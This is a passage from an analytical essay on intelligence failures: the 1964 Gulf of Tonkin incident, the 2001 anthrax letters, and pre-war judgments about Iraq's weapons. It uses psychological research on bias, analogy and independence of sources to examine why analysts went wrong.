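At 6:15 the next evening, a US Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned of a possible naval operation against the destroyers that night. Twenty-five minutes later, it sent a second warning that described the plans as imminent. The Marines had intercepted part of a message that told three boats to prepare for "military operations" but did not name a target. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the destroyers, did not know that the Marines had supplied the target themselves. He told his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent attack by torpedo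 boats.

The night was dark and stormy, and radar contacts kept appearing and vanishing. At about 9:34 pm, one seemed to approach the ships at almost 40 knots. When it turned away at 6,200 yards, officers on the Maddox concluded that it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from less than 1,000 yards. The destroyers opened fire and began turning sharply to avoid torpedoes.

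Whenever a ship made one of these turns, its rudder reflected the noise of its own propellers, and the sonar operators reported another torpedo. By the end, the crews had counted more than two dozen torpedoes and perhaps 13 boats, and the Turner Joy had fired over 300 rounds. Some sailors thought they saw a torpedo's wake or an enemy's lights. But pilots who flew to the positions shown on radar found no boats there. One of them, James Stockdale, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower".

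Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. He blamed freak weather and over-eager sonar operators, and said no one aboard the Maddox had seen any boats. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action, and an air search for wreckage in the morning. But he still thought there had been an attempted ambush at the start.

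### The order to strike

Herrick sent his doubts at 1:27 pm Washington time, 11 hours behind the gulf. The Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events* (1964), compiled later that month, shows that officials were already well on the way to a reprisal. McNamara and senior officers had started discussing one at 9:25 am, before the destroyers reported any shooting. At 9:55, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964), McNamara told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that he was inclined to do more than go after the boats. Nine minutes later General David Burchinal of the Joint Staff asked the Pacific command to suggest targets to hit "if they do, in fact, make this attack" (Department of Defense, *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August*).

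Johnson agreed to air strikes during a lunch that lasted from about 1:04 to about 2:50. Herrick sent his cable during that lunch, but it took at least an hour and a half to reach the Pentagon's command centre. Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, telephoned its contents to Burchinal at 1:59, but added a few minutes later that he had no doubt that the attack had happened.

By 4:08 Sharp was less sure. McNamara asked whether there might have been no attack at all, and Sharp said there was "a slight possibility" and recommended holding the order until they had a definite indication. McNamara replied that the strike was due in three hours, so even if confirmation took two, they would have an hour left to issue the order. He wanted preparations to go ahead.

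At 4:47 McNamara met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to "marshal the evidence". That is the chronology's own phrase, and it suggests people building a case more than people testing one. The strike order left the Pentagon two minutes after the meeting began. The meeting went on to list five reasons for believing in the attack:

- The Turner Joy had reported a searchlight and automatic gunfire.
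- One of the destroyers had reported seeing cockpit lights.
- An intercept said that a North Vietnamese boat had shot at two American planes.
- An intercept said that North Vietnam had "sacrificed" two boats.
- Sharp had determined that there was an attack.

Both intercepts, and part of Sharp's assurance, came from a single NSA translation, so three of the five reasons were not independent. Sharp still wanted more certainty at 4:40. At 5:23 he told Burchinal that he no longer had any doubt, citing the sacrificed boats mentioned in the translation and new reports from the Turner Joy. The American databases that all gave the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade were also not independent of one another.

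The deadline was largely the government's own choice. The Joint Chiefs had said the hour of the strike made no military difference, except that fewer people would be at the bases at first light. McNamara was worried about publicity. He did not want to announce the attack without announcing a response, or to announce the response before it had begun. The first planes took off nearly four hours later than planned, at 10:43 pm in Washington and mid-morning in the gulf. By then there had been several hours of daylight in which to look for wreckage of the boats the destroyers' crews claimed to have sunk.

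Historians still dispute whether Johnson wanted a pretext, since two months before the incident his officials had drafted a resolution like the one Congress later passed.

### How the intercepts became proof

According to Hanyok, the intercepts persuaded Johnson's officials because everything else was so confused. The first warning seemed to show that North Vietnam had planned an attack, and the later translation seemed to show that it had carried one out. Together, they let officials explain away the contradictions in between.

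The warning was wrong. A US Navy listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines intercepted the same message and took it to be about refuelling a boat damaged on 2 August. The Vietnamese phrase that the Marines read as "military operations" can also mean a long march or, for a ship, a voyage. At about the time the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that a tug would tow two damaged torpedo boats to port. Of the three boats in Phu Bai's warning, one was due to be towed and the other two spent the night helping with the salvage.

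The NSA did not withdraw the warning. It suggested instead that boats from a different base, Quang Khe, had attacked. Those boats carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculates that they would have had to travel more than 50% faster than their top speed to reach the destroyers in time.

The NSA issued its translation of the second intercept at 3:33 pm, while officials in Washington were looking for confirmation. According to this translation, the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". But San Miguel, which had intercepted the message, had translated the loss as two comrades, not two ships. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts told him it could mean either two boats or two men, so some officials knew that the wording was doubtful.

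The NSA had also combined two messages into one. The second had its own serial number and described aircraft falling into the sea. Hanyok thinks its senders had probably seen the flares and illuminating shells that the Americans used that night. The first message fits the fight of 2 August better, because North Vietnam lost men in that fight and claimed to have hit planes.

The timing also makes it very unlikely that the first message reported losses in that night's battle. The North Vietnamese logged it for transmission at 10:42 pm, only about an hour after the destroyers had opened fire and while they were still shooting. Someone had to write and encode it before that, and its probable sender, the headquarters in Haiphong, must have received the information from somewhere else. The translation did not give the time of logging or of interception. Readers in Washington saw only that the translation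 had arrived after the battle, and took it for a report on the battle.

The NSA's analysts were unsure which fight the message described. According to one of the linguists, they decided it was about 4 August because the time of interception matched the time of the shooting. That match should have made them doubt the connection.

Hanyok could not find the original Vietnamese text or San Miguel's full translation, so nobody can now establish how "comrades" became "ships". But his case doesn't depend on that word alone. On 2 August the Americans had intercepted tracking reports, orders and radio traffic between the boats, but during the supposed battle on 4 August they intercepted nothing comparable, and no radar signals from the boats.

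Radio silence can also help show whether an attack happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is 90% sure of an attack, and that listeners would miss all the radio traffic of a real attack only 5% of the time. If there was no attack, they would certainly hear none. Silence then divides the odds of an attack by 20, so the official should lower his estimate from 90% to about 31%. He can only do this if someone tells him about the silence, and the NSA's reports on the incident never mentioned it.

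### Why the NSA kept to its story

In October 1964 the NSA completed a chronology that became its standard answer to questions about the incident. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack, and the chronology used only the six that could suggest aggressive intentions. The other 53 included reports on the salvage work and evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were.

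The agency's earlier summaries had also altered some of the evidence they quoted. A North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two propeller planes, probably American, but a summary called them bombers and suggested that North Vietnamese aircraft had been shadowing the destroyers. An instruction about what to do "when you meet the enemy" became a statement that a squadron commander had met the enemy. The summaries also left out a message from 6 August in which the North Vietnamese described fighting the Americans on 2 and 5 August but did not mention the night of the 4th.

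Hanyok thinks the NSA's staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it. He found no evidence of a conspiracy. He accepts that working conditions were bad. The crisis team was small and worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two before. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that everyone wanted the intercepts immediately and did not want anyone to take time to analyse them. But Hanyok does not think these conditions explain what happened, because the selective reporting went on long after the crisis had ended.

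This is a more deliberate version of biased assimilation, since they kept the contrary reports from their readers rather than just discounting them. Hanyok also rejects the idea that they were giving the administration what it wanted, partly because they firmly denied it. Their denial is weak evidence, as few people would admit to doing that. They may also have had a motive unrelated to orders. Correcting the translation would have been embarrassing before the air strikes, and afterwards it would have meant telling the president that he had bombed a country because of the NSA's mistake.

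Hanyok's study caused an argument inside the NSA. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, wrote *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) to refute some of Hanyok's statements, but he called Hanyok's case that there had been no second attack "even more convincing" than earlier ones.

### Busy observers and threatened organizations

Psychologists have studied several ways pressure might distort judgments like these. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, divided how people judge others into three steps. Observers identify what someone is doing, infer a trait from it, and then correct the inference for the person's circumstances. Rosset proposed a similar two-step account after her timed experiments, but hers is about intention rather than character. Gilbert and colleagues argued that the correction takes the most effort, so busy people are most likely to skip it.

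In their first experiment, students watched a silent film of a woman who looked anxious. Some learned that she was discussing embarrassing topics, which would make almost anyone anxious. Students who only had to judge her took this into account. Students who also had to memorize the topics did not, even though the topics they were memorizing explained her behaviour.

*Gilbert, Pelham, & Krull (1988)*, a teaching summary from Carleton College, describes the second experiment. In it, 63 students heard someone read a speech for or against abortion and judged the speaker's real opinion. They knew that the experimenters had assigned the side, but again, preoccupied students did not take this into account. In later experiments, people could sometimes correct such judgments once they were no longer preoccupied.

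On 4 August McNamara was busy with targets, mines, reinforcements and the timing of an announcement. The chronology records no discussion before the strike order of why North Vietnam might have attacked. But the experiments tested how people explain behaviour they have actually seen, and the main mistake in Washington was to believe in an attack that had not occurred. At a National Security Council meeting that evening the CIA's director, John McCone, did allow for circumstances. He told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were reacting defensively to attacks on their islands, which was a sensible explanation, but he too assumed that they had attacked.

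In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threatened organizations take in less information, fall back on familiar responses and concentrate control at the top. They drew this theory from earlier research, and Tonkin fits only part of it. McNamara took personal control of the response, as the theory predicts, but the NSA's director was out of town, and its senior managers left the crisis team largely to itself. Messages to Washington were also plentiful, with so many urgent ones that they choked the circuit and Sharp had to tell people to stop using the highest priority.

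Cognitive rigidity means considering fewer explanations and options, and revising them less. McNamara's group compared several options, including four kinds of air strike and the mining of ports, but it planned all of them on the assumption that North Vietnam had attacked. People can therefore consider many responses to an event without reconsidering their explanation of it.

### Did pressure cause the mistake?

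To look for rigidity in the words of national leaders, Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored leaders' messages on a seven-point scale in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977). The scale ran from simple messages, which recognized only one point of view, to complex ones, which recognized several and related them to each other. Messages were simpler in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) than in the three that did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). As the crises reached their peak, the messages became simpler in 1914 and more complex in 1962.

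Five crises are too few to establish a general rule, and simple messages may result from the decision to fight rather than cause it. A leader who has chosen war no longer needs to weigh the other side's position in public and has good reason to sound certain. At Tonkin, for example, Johnson agreed to the strike at lunch, and most of what officials said that afternoon was about how and when to carry it out. Their words would score low on complexity, but the scores would reveal little about how they had reached the decision.

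Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who will be under pressure. But memorizing a list of topics is much less stressful than believing that torpedoes are coming. Herrick, who had just spent two hours under what he thought was attack, was asking for a pause while officials thousands of miles away were choosing targets. If fear and strain were what mainly damaged judgment, the people on the ships should have been the most certain of an attack and the officials in Washington the most doubtful. Herrick may simply have had better information. He knew how his instruments and crew had behaved, whereas Washington had a series of alarming messages and later a translation that seemed conclusive.

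Haste probably mattered on 4 August, because a few more hours would have allowed a search for wreckage and a comparison of the NSA's translation with San Miguel's. But more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for contrary evidence, and the NSA did not do so even though it had until October.

A similar incident occurred six weeks later, on 18 September, when two other American destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs again prepared a retaliatory strike, but this time they ordered a search of the area first. The search found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not order the strike. The comparison with August is imperfect, because Johnson already had his resolution from Congress and had reason to distrust such reports. According to Hanyok, Johnson had remarked only days after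 the August incident that "those damn, stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish".

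## The anthrax letters of 2001: reading an attack through the last one

When reports of a second attack came in from the Gulf of Tonkin, American officials had a real attack from two days earlier fresh in their minds. In the autumn of 2001, Americans also had a recent attack in mind, that of 11 September, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. A week later, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. The letters were a deliberate crime rather than an accident, but many people wrongly blamed al-Qaeda or Iraq for them. Investigators later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

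### The letters and the clay

According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the sender posted letters to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post on 17 or 18 September, and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy between 6 and 9 October. At least one more letter probably went to a publishing company in Florida, but nobody found it. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died: a photo editor at the Florida company, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

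Each note was dated "09-11-01" and ended with "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great". In the first two, the writer told the reader to take penicillin, but misspelled the word. The sender posted the first letters no earlier than 17 September, so the date seems meant to make readers connect the letters with the hijackings.

Many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq of sending the letters. In November the Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, called it "commonsensical" to suspect them rather than an American like Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had sent bombs to people for 17 years. Glenn Greenwald's Salon column *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (2007) traces much of the suspicion of Iraq to one television report. On 26 October Brian Ross of ABC News said that tests had found bentonite in the Daschle letter. Ross called bentonite,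 a clay that can stop spores from sticking together so that they float in the air, "a trademark of Saddam Hussein's biological weapons program".

The report was wrong. Three days later the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said an army laboratory had found no aluminium in the powder, which ruled out bentonite (CNN's *Fleischer Debunks Report that Anthrax is Iraqi in Origin* (2001)). Even a correct report would have been weak evidence against Iraq. Companies mine bentonite in Wyoming and South Dakota and sell it as cat litter, so an American could easily have bought some. ABC's presenter said Iraq was the only country known to have used it in biological weapons, but that is little evidence of what a private culprit would use.

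Greenwald concluded that Ross's sources had made the story up to incriminate Saddam Hussein. According to CBS News' *Bentonite Revisited*, Ross later said that his sources were current and former government scientists who had seen a brownish substance under a microscope and at first taken it for bentonite. Chemical tests then showed that it was a silica. Ross had an interest in defending his sources, but his explanation is plausible, because later tests did find a lot of silicon in the spores. If he was right, Greenwald mistook an honest error for a plot. Ross had cited at least four sources, but if they all relied on the same first look, they were no more independent than the reports that convinced the Joint Chiefs in 1964.

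### A flask in Maryland

The FBI was less certain than the journalists. According to the Department of Justice, the FBI's task force did not know in the early years whether a state, a foreign terrorist organization, an American group or an individual had sent the letters. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland had kept the strain since then, but laboratories in other countries also had it.

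The investigators needed a finer comparison. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, mutations caused some to form unusual-looking colonies. The FBI had tests developed for four of these mutations and used them on samples from laboratories that held the strain. In 2007 it concluded that the spores in the letters descended from those in a flask called RMR-1029, which the microbiologist Bruce Ivins had created and kept at the Army institute.

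The task force then investigated everyone with access to the flask and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. Besides the genetic evidence, it cited his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. It also cited a possible motive, because his life's work seemed likely to fail without some unexpected event. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

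At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee of scientists examined the laboratory work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch. The powder did not come straight from the flask, so someone would have had to grow new spores from it and purify them. The committee also found no sign that anyone had added a silicon-based substance to make the spores float, because the silicon was inside the spores' coats rather than on their surface.

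Late in its work, the committee learned of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme, and it asked for a more thorough review of those samples. It did not examine the rest of the criminal investigation and took no view on Ivins's guilt. The evidence points to the Army laboratory far more than to Iraq, but the case against Ivins is less certain than the Department of Justice made it sound.

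### What an analogy brings with it

People who blamed al-Qaeda or Iraq for the anthrax letters were reasoning by analogy with September 11. The letters, like the hijackings, killed civilians and were aimed at New York and Washington, and they used the language of Islamist militants. Since foreign terrorists had carried out the hijackings, it seemed likely that foreign terrorists had also sent the letters.

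People who draw an analogy like this can carry over the culprit, the motive (war on the United States) and the remedy (military action abroad) from the earlier attack without examining each one separately. If the sender worked in an American laboratory, invading another country would do nothing to stop him, but tighter control over who could handle anthrax might.

Richard Cohen, a Washington Post columnist quoted in Salon, described in 2004 how he had come to support the invasion of Iraq. He wrote of Saddam, "I linked him to anthrax, which I linked to Sept. 11," so he had wanted to go to the source "and get him before he could get us". The hijackings made it seem that a foreign enemy was still attacking, and Iraq's past work on anthrax made Iraq seem the likely one, but neither showed that Iraq had sent the letters.

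The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this kind of reasoning in *Analogies at War*, which uses interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain why the United States intervened in Vietnam. Khong argues that analogies help decision-makers do six things: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a possible response, and assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. At least the first three appear in Cohen's column, where he saw the letters as part of a continuing attack, expected more attacks and thought the answer was to remove Saddam.

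An experiment suggests that even irrelevant details can prompt an analogy. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars, and the other contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. How the refugees travelled should not affect whether to send troops, but students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention. The students had only a short description of the crisis, so these details probably influenced them more than they would an official with a full file. The date and slogans in the anthrax letters, unlike the details in the experiment, were relevant evidence about the sender, who had chosen them, but people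 had to ask why the sender had included them.

### Why 11 September came to mind

Jervis argued in 1968 that analogies often come before careful analysis. When President Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he thought at once of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Jervis listed five factors that affect which past event a leader thinks of, none of which depends on how well that event fits the new one.

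According to Jervis, how strongly an earlier event shapes a leader's view of a new one depends partly on how many similar cases the leader knows. By 2001 American officials knew of several attacks by al-Qaeda, including the bombings of two embassies in 1998 and of the destroyer Cole in 2000. A second factor is the earlier event's importance to the country, and few events in American history had mattered as much as the hijackings. A third is the leader's personal involvement. Many officials had fled their offices on 11 September. In October they were in danger again, when tests found anthrax on a machine for opening mail sent to the White House, and mailroom employees had to be tested (PBS's *Latest Anthrax Developments*). Jervis meant involvement in the earlier event, but the new danger presumably kept that event in officials' minds.

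All three factors favour recent events. Jervis thought they helped explain why Britain and France, believing that misunderstandings had caused the First World War, were slow to confront Hitler. He thought they also helped explain why Western governments later viewed the Soviet Union and China in light of their failure to stop Hitler.

A past event also comes to mind more easily if it fits what the leader already believes. Some American officials had wanted to confront Iraq before the first letter arrived, and an explanation that made Iraq part of the same war suited them. General Wayne Downing, a White House counterterrorism official, favoured war. According to a book that Salon quotes, after an early test seemed to show that the spores were highly refined, he shouted to several aides, "This is definitely Saddam!"

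Jervis's remaining factor, a lack of other analogies, explains less. Americans knew about Kaczynski, who resembled the sender more closely than the hijackers did in that he had worked alone, used the post and had scientific training. The Weekly Standard mentioned him, but only to dismiss the comparison. He had killed three people in 17 years, and the 11 September attacks were only a few weeks old.

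### Reasons or excuses?

Sceptics object that leaders first decide what to do and then pick an analogy to justify it to the public. If so, correcting the analogy would not change the policy. Khong replies that leaders also use analogies in private, where they have no public to persuade. In *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021), he quotes a note that President Johnson scribbled to himself while considering intervention in Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." Britain and France had given in to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich.

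The note makes it hard to believe that Johnson used the analogy only for show. It cannot prove that the analogy changed his decision, because people also look for reasons to reassure themselves. The way Johnson's officials used the Korean War is stronger evidence. They took it both as a reason to intervene and as a warning against going too far, and the warning would have been of little use to someone who only wanted to win support for a war.

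In 2001 the objection fits some people better than others. Laurie Mylroie of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had an article linking Saddam to the hijackings ready by 13 September, before the sender had posted the first letters, so the letters cannot have first made her suspect him. She later cited "tremendous evidence" that Iraq was connected to the anthrax. Cohen said that anthrax had played a role in his decision to support the war, which he later regretted. His recollection may be self-serving, since panic is a forgivable reason for a mistake, but he was no longer trying to justify the war.

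### When a resemblance is good evidence

Decision-makers cannot simply stop using analogies. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that in a crisis, history is all they have to inform them. One criterion for judging an analogy, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, is that the similarities must be relevant to the conclusion. The Ames strain was relevant to who sent the letters, because the sender had to get it from somewhere. The letters' timing, soon after the hijackings, was much less relevant, since anyone could have chosen to send them then.

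It also matters whether someone could have faked the resemblance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading the notes an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that foreign terrorists sent them and a 40% chance that an American did. Suppose also that foreign terrorists would write such slogans 90% of the time. If the investigator assumes that only 5% of American culprits would, the notes raise the chance of foreign terrorists to about 96%. But an American might well write the slogans to divert suspicion. If half of American culprits would, the chance rises only to about 73%.

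Unlike al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September, the letters also came with warnings. The first ones told readers to take an antibiotic, and the later ones told them that the powder was anthrax. People trying to kill as many Americans as possible would have had good reason to leave these warnings out.

Jervis warned that Hitler's career does not change the odds that some other state today is an aggressor. The hijackings were better evidence about al-Qaeda, which still existed and might strike again, so it was reasonable to suspect it in October 2001. They gave much less reason to suspect Iraq, which had not carried them out. But even an actor's own record can mislead. For at least ten years after Germany defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen thought the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was planning more aggression, when according to Jervis his main aim was to keep things as they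 were.

A better analogy would have given the investigators only limited help. Anyone reasoning from Kaczynski would have looked for a lone American with scientific training. In August 2002 it became widely known that the FBI was investigating Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army institute who fit that description. His work had given him access to the Ames strain, and he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax, though he had an infection that it could treat. The FBI later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins's flask was kept.

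## Iraq's weapons programmes, 2001 to 2003: analysts and ambiguous evidence

In October 2002, a year after the anthrax letters, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade, and that it had biological weapons and probably a stockpile of chemical ones. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found almost none of this. In 2005 a presidential commission chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", the Arms Control Association reported.

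The analysts had to work out why an adversary was buying certain goods and hiding certain things, rather than why an accident had happened. Each act had more than one possible explanation. The evidence they relied on most was a shipment of aluminium tubes.

### Rotors or rockets?

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN rules barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose, so the attempt was suspicious in itself.

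The CIA concluded that the tubes Iraq wanted were rotors, the spinning parts of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the form needed for a bomb. In June 2001 the agency claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched the Zippe centrifuge, a published design from the 1950s. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls this "transparent nonsense" and cites a later Senate investigation, which found that the tubes matched none of Zippe's designs. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Robb-Silberman report, the CIA argued in its defence that Zippe's description could be read as allowing walls between 1.0 and 2.8 mm thick. The tubes Iraq wanted had walls thicker than 2.8 mm.

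The US Department of Energy, which employs the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq had made since the 1980s. Its analysts wrote in *Iraq*, a technical note from September 2002, that inspectors had counted 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in Iraq in 1996. Iraq had also asked for tubes with an anodized outer surface, a protective coating that is standard on rockets but would be a nuisance in a centrifuge.

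Both sides agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. But tests at a national laboratory showed that these centrifuges would enrich uranium poorly, so Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy noted that no country trying to acquire a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

Specialists on conventional weapons at the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center reassured the CIA by saying that the tubes would make poor rockets. They thought the walls were too thick and the tolerances (the permitted variations in size) needlessly tight. The center's two main rocket analysts later admitted that they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. That rocket's walls were exactly as thick as those of the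 tubes.

A CIA officer suggested that the agency get the specifications for the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied, and compare them with the tubes. In early September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### How the agencies voted

In the October estimate, the CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. In a passage the Carnegie Endowment quotes, the State Department's analysts based their dissent partly on the very large quantities of tubes, the way the Iraqis had tested them and the Iraqis' "atypical lack of attention to operational security".

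The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the DIA said they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes, but the department relied on other signs, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The main uranium reports turned out to be based on forged documents. One of the department's analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding.

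The majority agreed on the conclusion but not on the reasons for it. One group relied on the tubes, which the Department of Energy thought were for rockets. The department relied on different evidence, which the others considered insufficient by itself. The phrase "most agencies believe" hid this disagreement and gave the department's opinion on centrifuges no more weight than the opinions of agencies with no nuclear expertise.

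The agencies had already been arguing about the tubes for a year and a half when they began the estimate, so haste is not a good explanation for the mistake, even though they had only three weeks to write it.

### The engineers' reasons

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to Iraq in late 2002 and also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. In March 2003 their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of any other purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, agreed and found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

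It was unclear why Iraq had wanted such precisely made tubes for an ordinary rocket, and the CIA and DIA had taken the tight tolerances as a sign of a nuclear purpose. The Survey Group learned that the rockets were inaccurate and that the head of Iraq's military industries demanded quick results. His engineers had no time to study the causes, so they tightened some specifications and hoped this would help. Some engineers wanted to appear to be dealing with the problem, and the lead production engineer feared being blamed for rejected parts.

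Jervis thinks outsiders tend to miss situational explanations like this one. But the analysts could have doubted that the tolerances were evidence of centrifuges without knowing about the frightened engineers. The Department of Energy had noted that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying equipment.

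The rocket explanation did not fully account for Iraq's behaviour. In the last months before the war, Iraq was accepting cruder tubes made domestically while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this mostly to inefficient bureaucracy and fear of senior officials.

### What the agencies learned from 1991

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they saw no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. Iraq then concealed from them what remained of this work, and made a fuller disclosure only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had also made far more biological weapons than the agencies had estimated.

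The analysts correctly concluded from this that Iraq could hide a large programme. In 2002, according to the National Intelligence Council, they worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to start by assuming that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticized analysts for becoming so sure of this that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had none. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

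Analysts also used Iraq's skill at hiding things to explain evidence that did not fit their belief that it had weapons programmes. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story". When satellite images did not show mobile weapons plants at a reported site, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them from the satellites. The CIA told policymakers that it had little information about Iraq's programmes, and suggested that this was partly because Iraq hid them so well.

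As with the radio silence in the Gulf of Tonkin, finding nothing should have lowered the analysts' estimate of the probability that Iraq had a programme, or left it unchanged if they thought Iraq could hide one perfectly. Concealment could explain the missing evidence, but the lack of evidence could not make a programme more likely. The analysts went further than biased assimilation, because they treated some of the evidence against their view as support for it.

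Saddam behaved as though he had something to hide. According to the Survey Group, he had destroyed his stockpiles after the Gulf War to get UN sanctions lifted. It found that he kept obstructing inspectors because he also wanted to look strong to his neighbours and his own people. The commission doubted that analysts would have reached a different conclusion even if they had considered his political position, but it faulted them for never considering that his denials might be true.

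### One source that looked like several

The agencies' confidence about biological weapons came mostly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service handled him, and between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports of his claims that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants.

The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, and said he spoke no English. An American official who managed to meet him in May 2000 found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In April 2002 a second foreign service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make up information, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had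 put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

Nobody took responsibility for checking whether the source was honest. The DIA's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" and left it to the analysts to decide whether his reports were credible. The analysts judged the reports by whether they were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already knew, tests that a knowledgeable liar could pass.

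Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to confirm Curveball's story. One was a man connected with an Iraqi exile group. The DIA had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, which went into the October estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, travel records showed that Curveball had not been in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons plant, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

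The way agencies wrote and shared reports made it hard to see how few sources the reports relied on. Readers of CIA reports usually could not tell whether several came from the same informant or different ones. Officials who read short items on the same subject every morning could mistake repetition for confirmation. Foreign services also exchanged intelligence without saying where they got it, so one service could seem to confirm another when both had the same source. This is the same problem as the outdated databases before the Belgrade bombing, but it involved several governments.

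### Judgments built on judgments

Errors also grew because analysts based one uncertain judgment on another without passing on the uncertainty. The commission calls this layering. Analysts claimed in the estimate that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile within the past year. They based this claim largely on satellite photographs of vehicles moving goods at ammunition depots. They took this traffic for shipments of chemical weapons, but it was probably routine maintenance and supply.

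Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80% sure that lorries are carrying chemical weapons. If they are, she is 80% sure that Iraq made the weapons recently, and if it did, she is 80% sure that it is still making them. The chance that all three are true is about 51%. If she treats each step as settled before taking the next, she will tell her readers that the chance is 80%.

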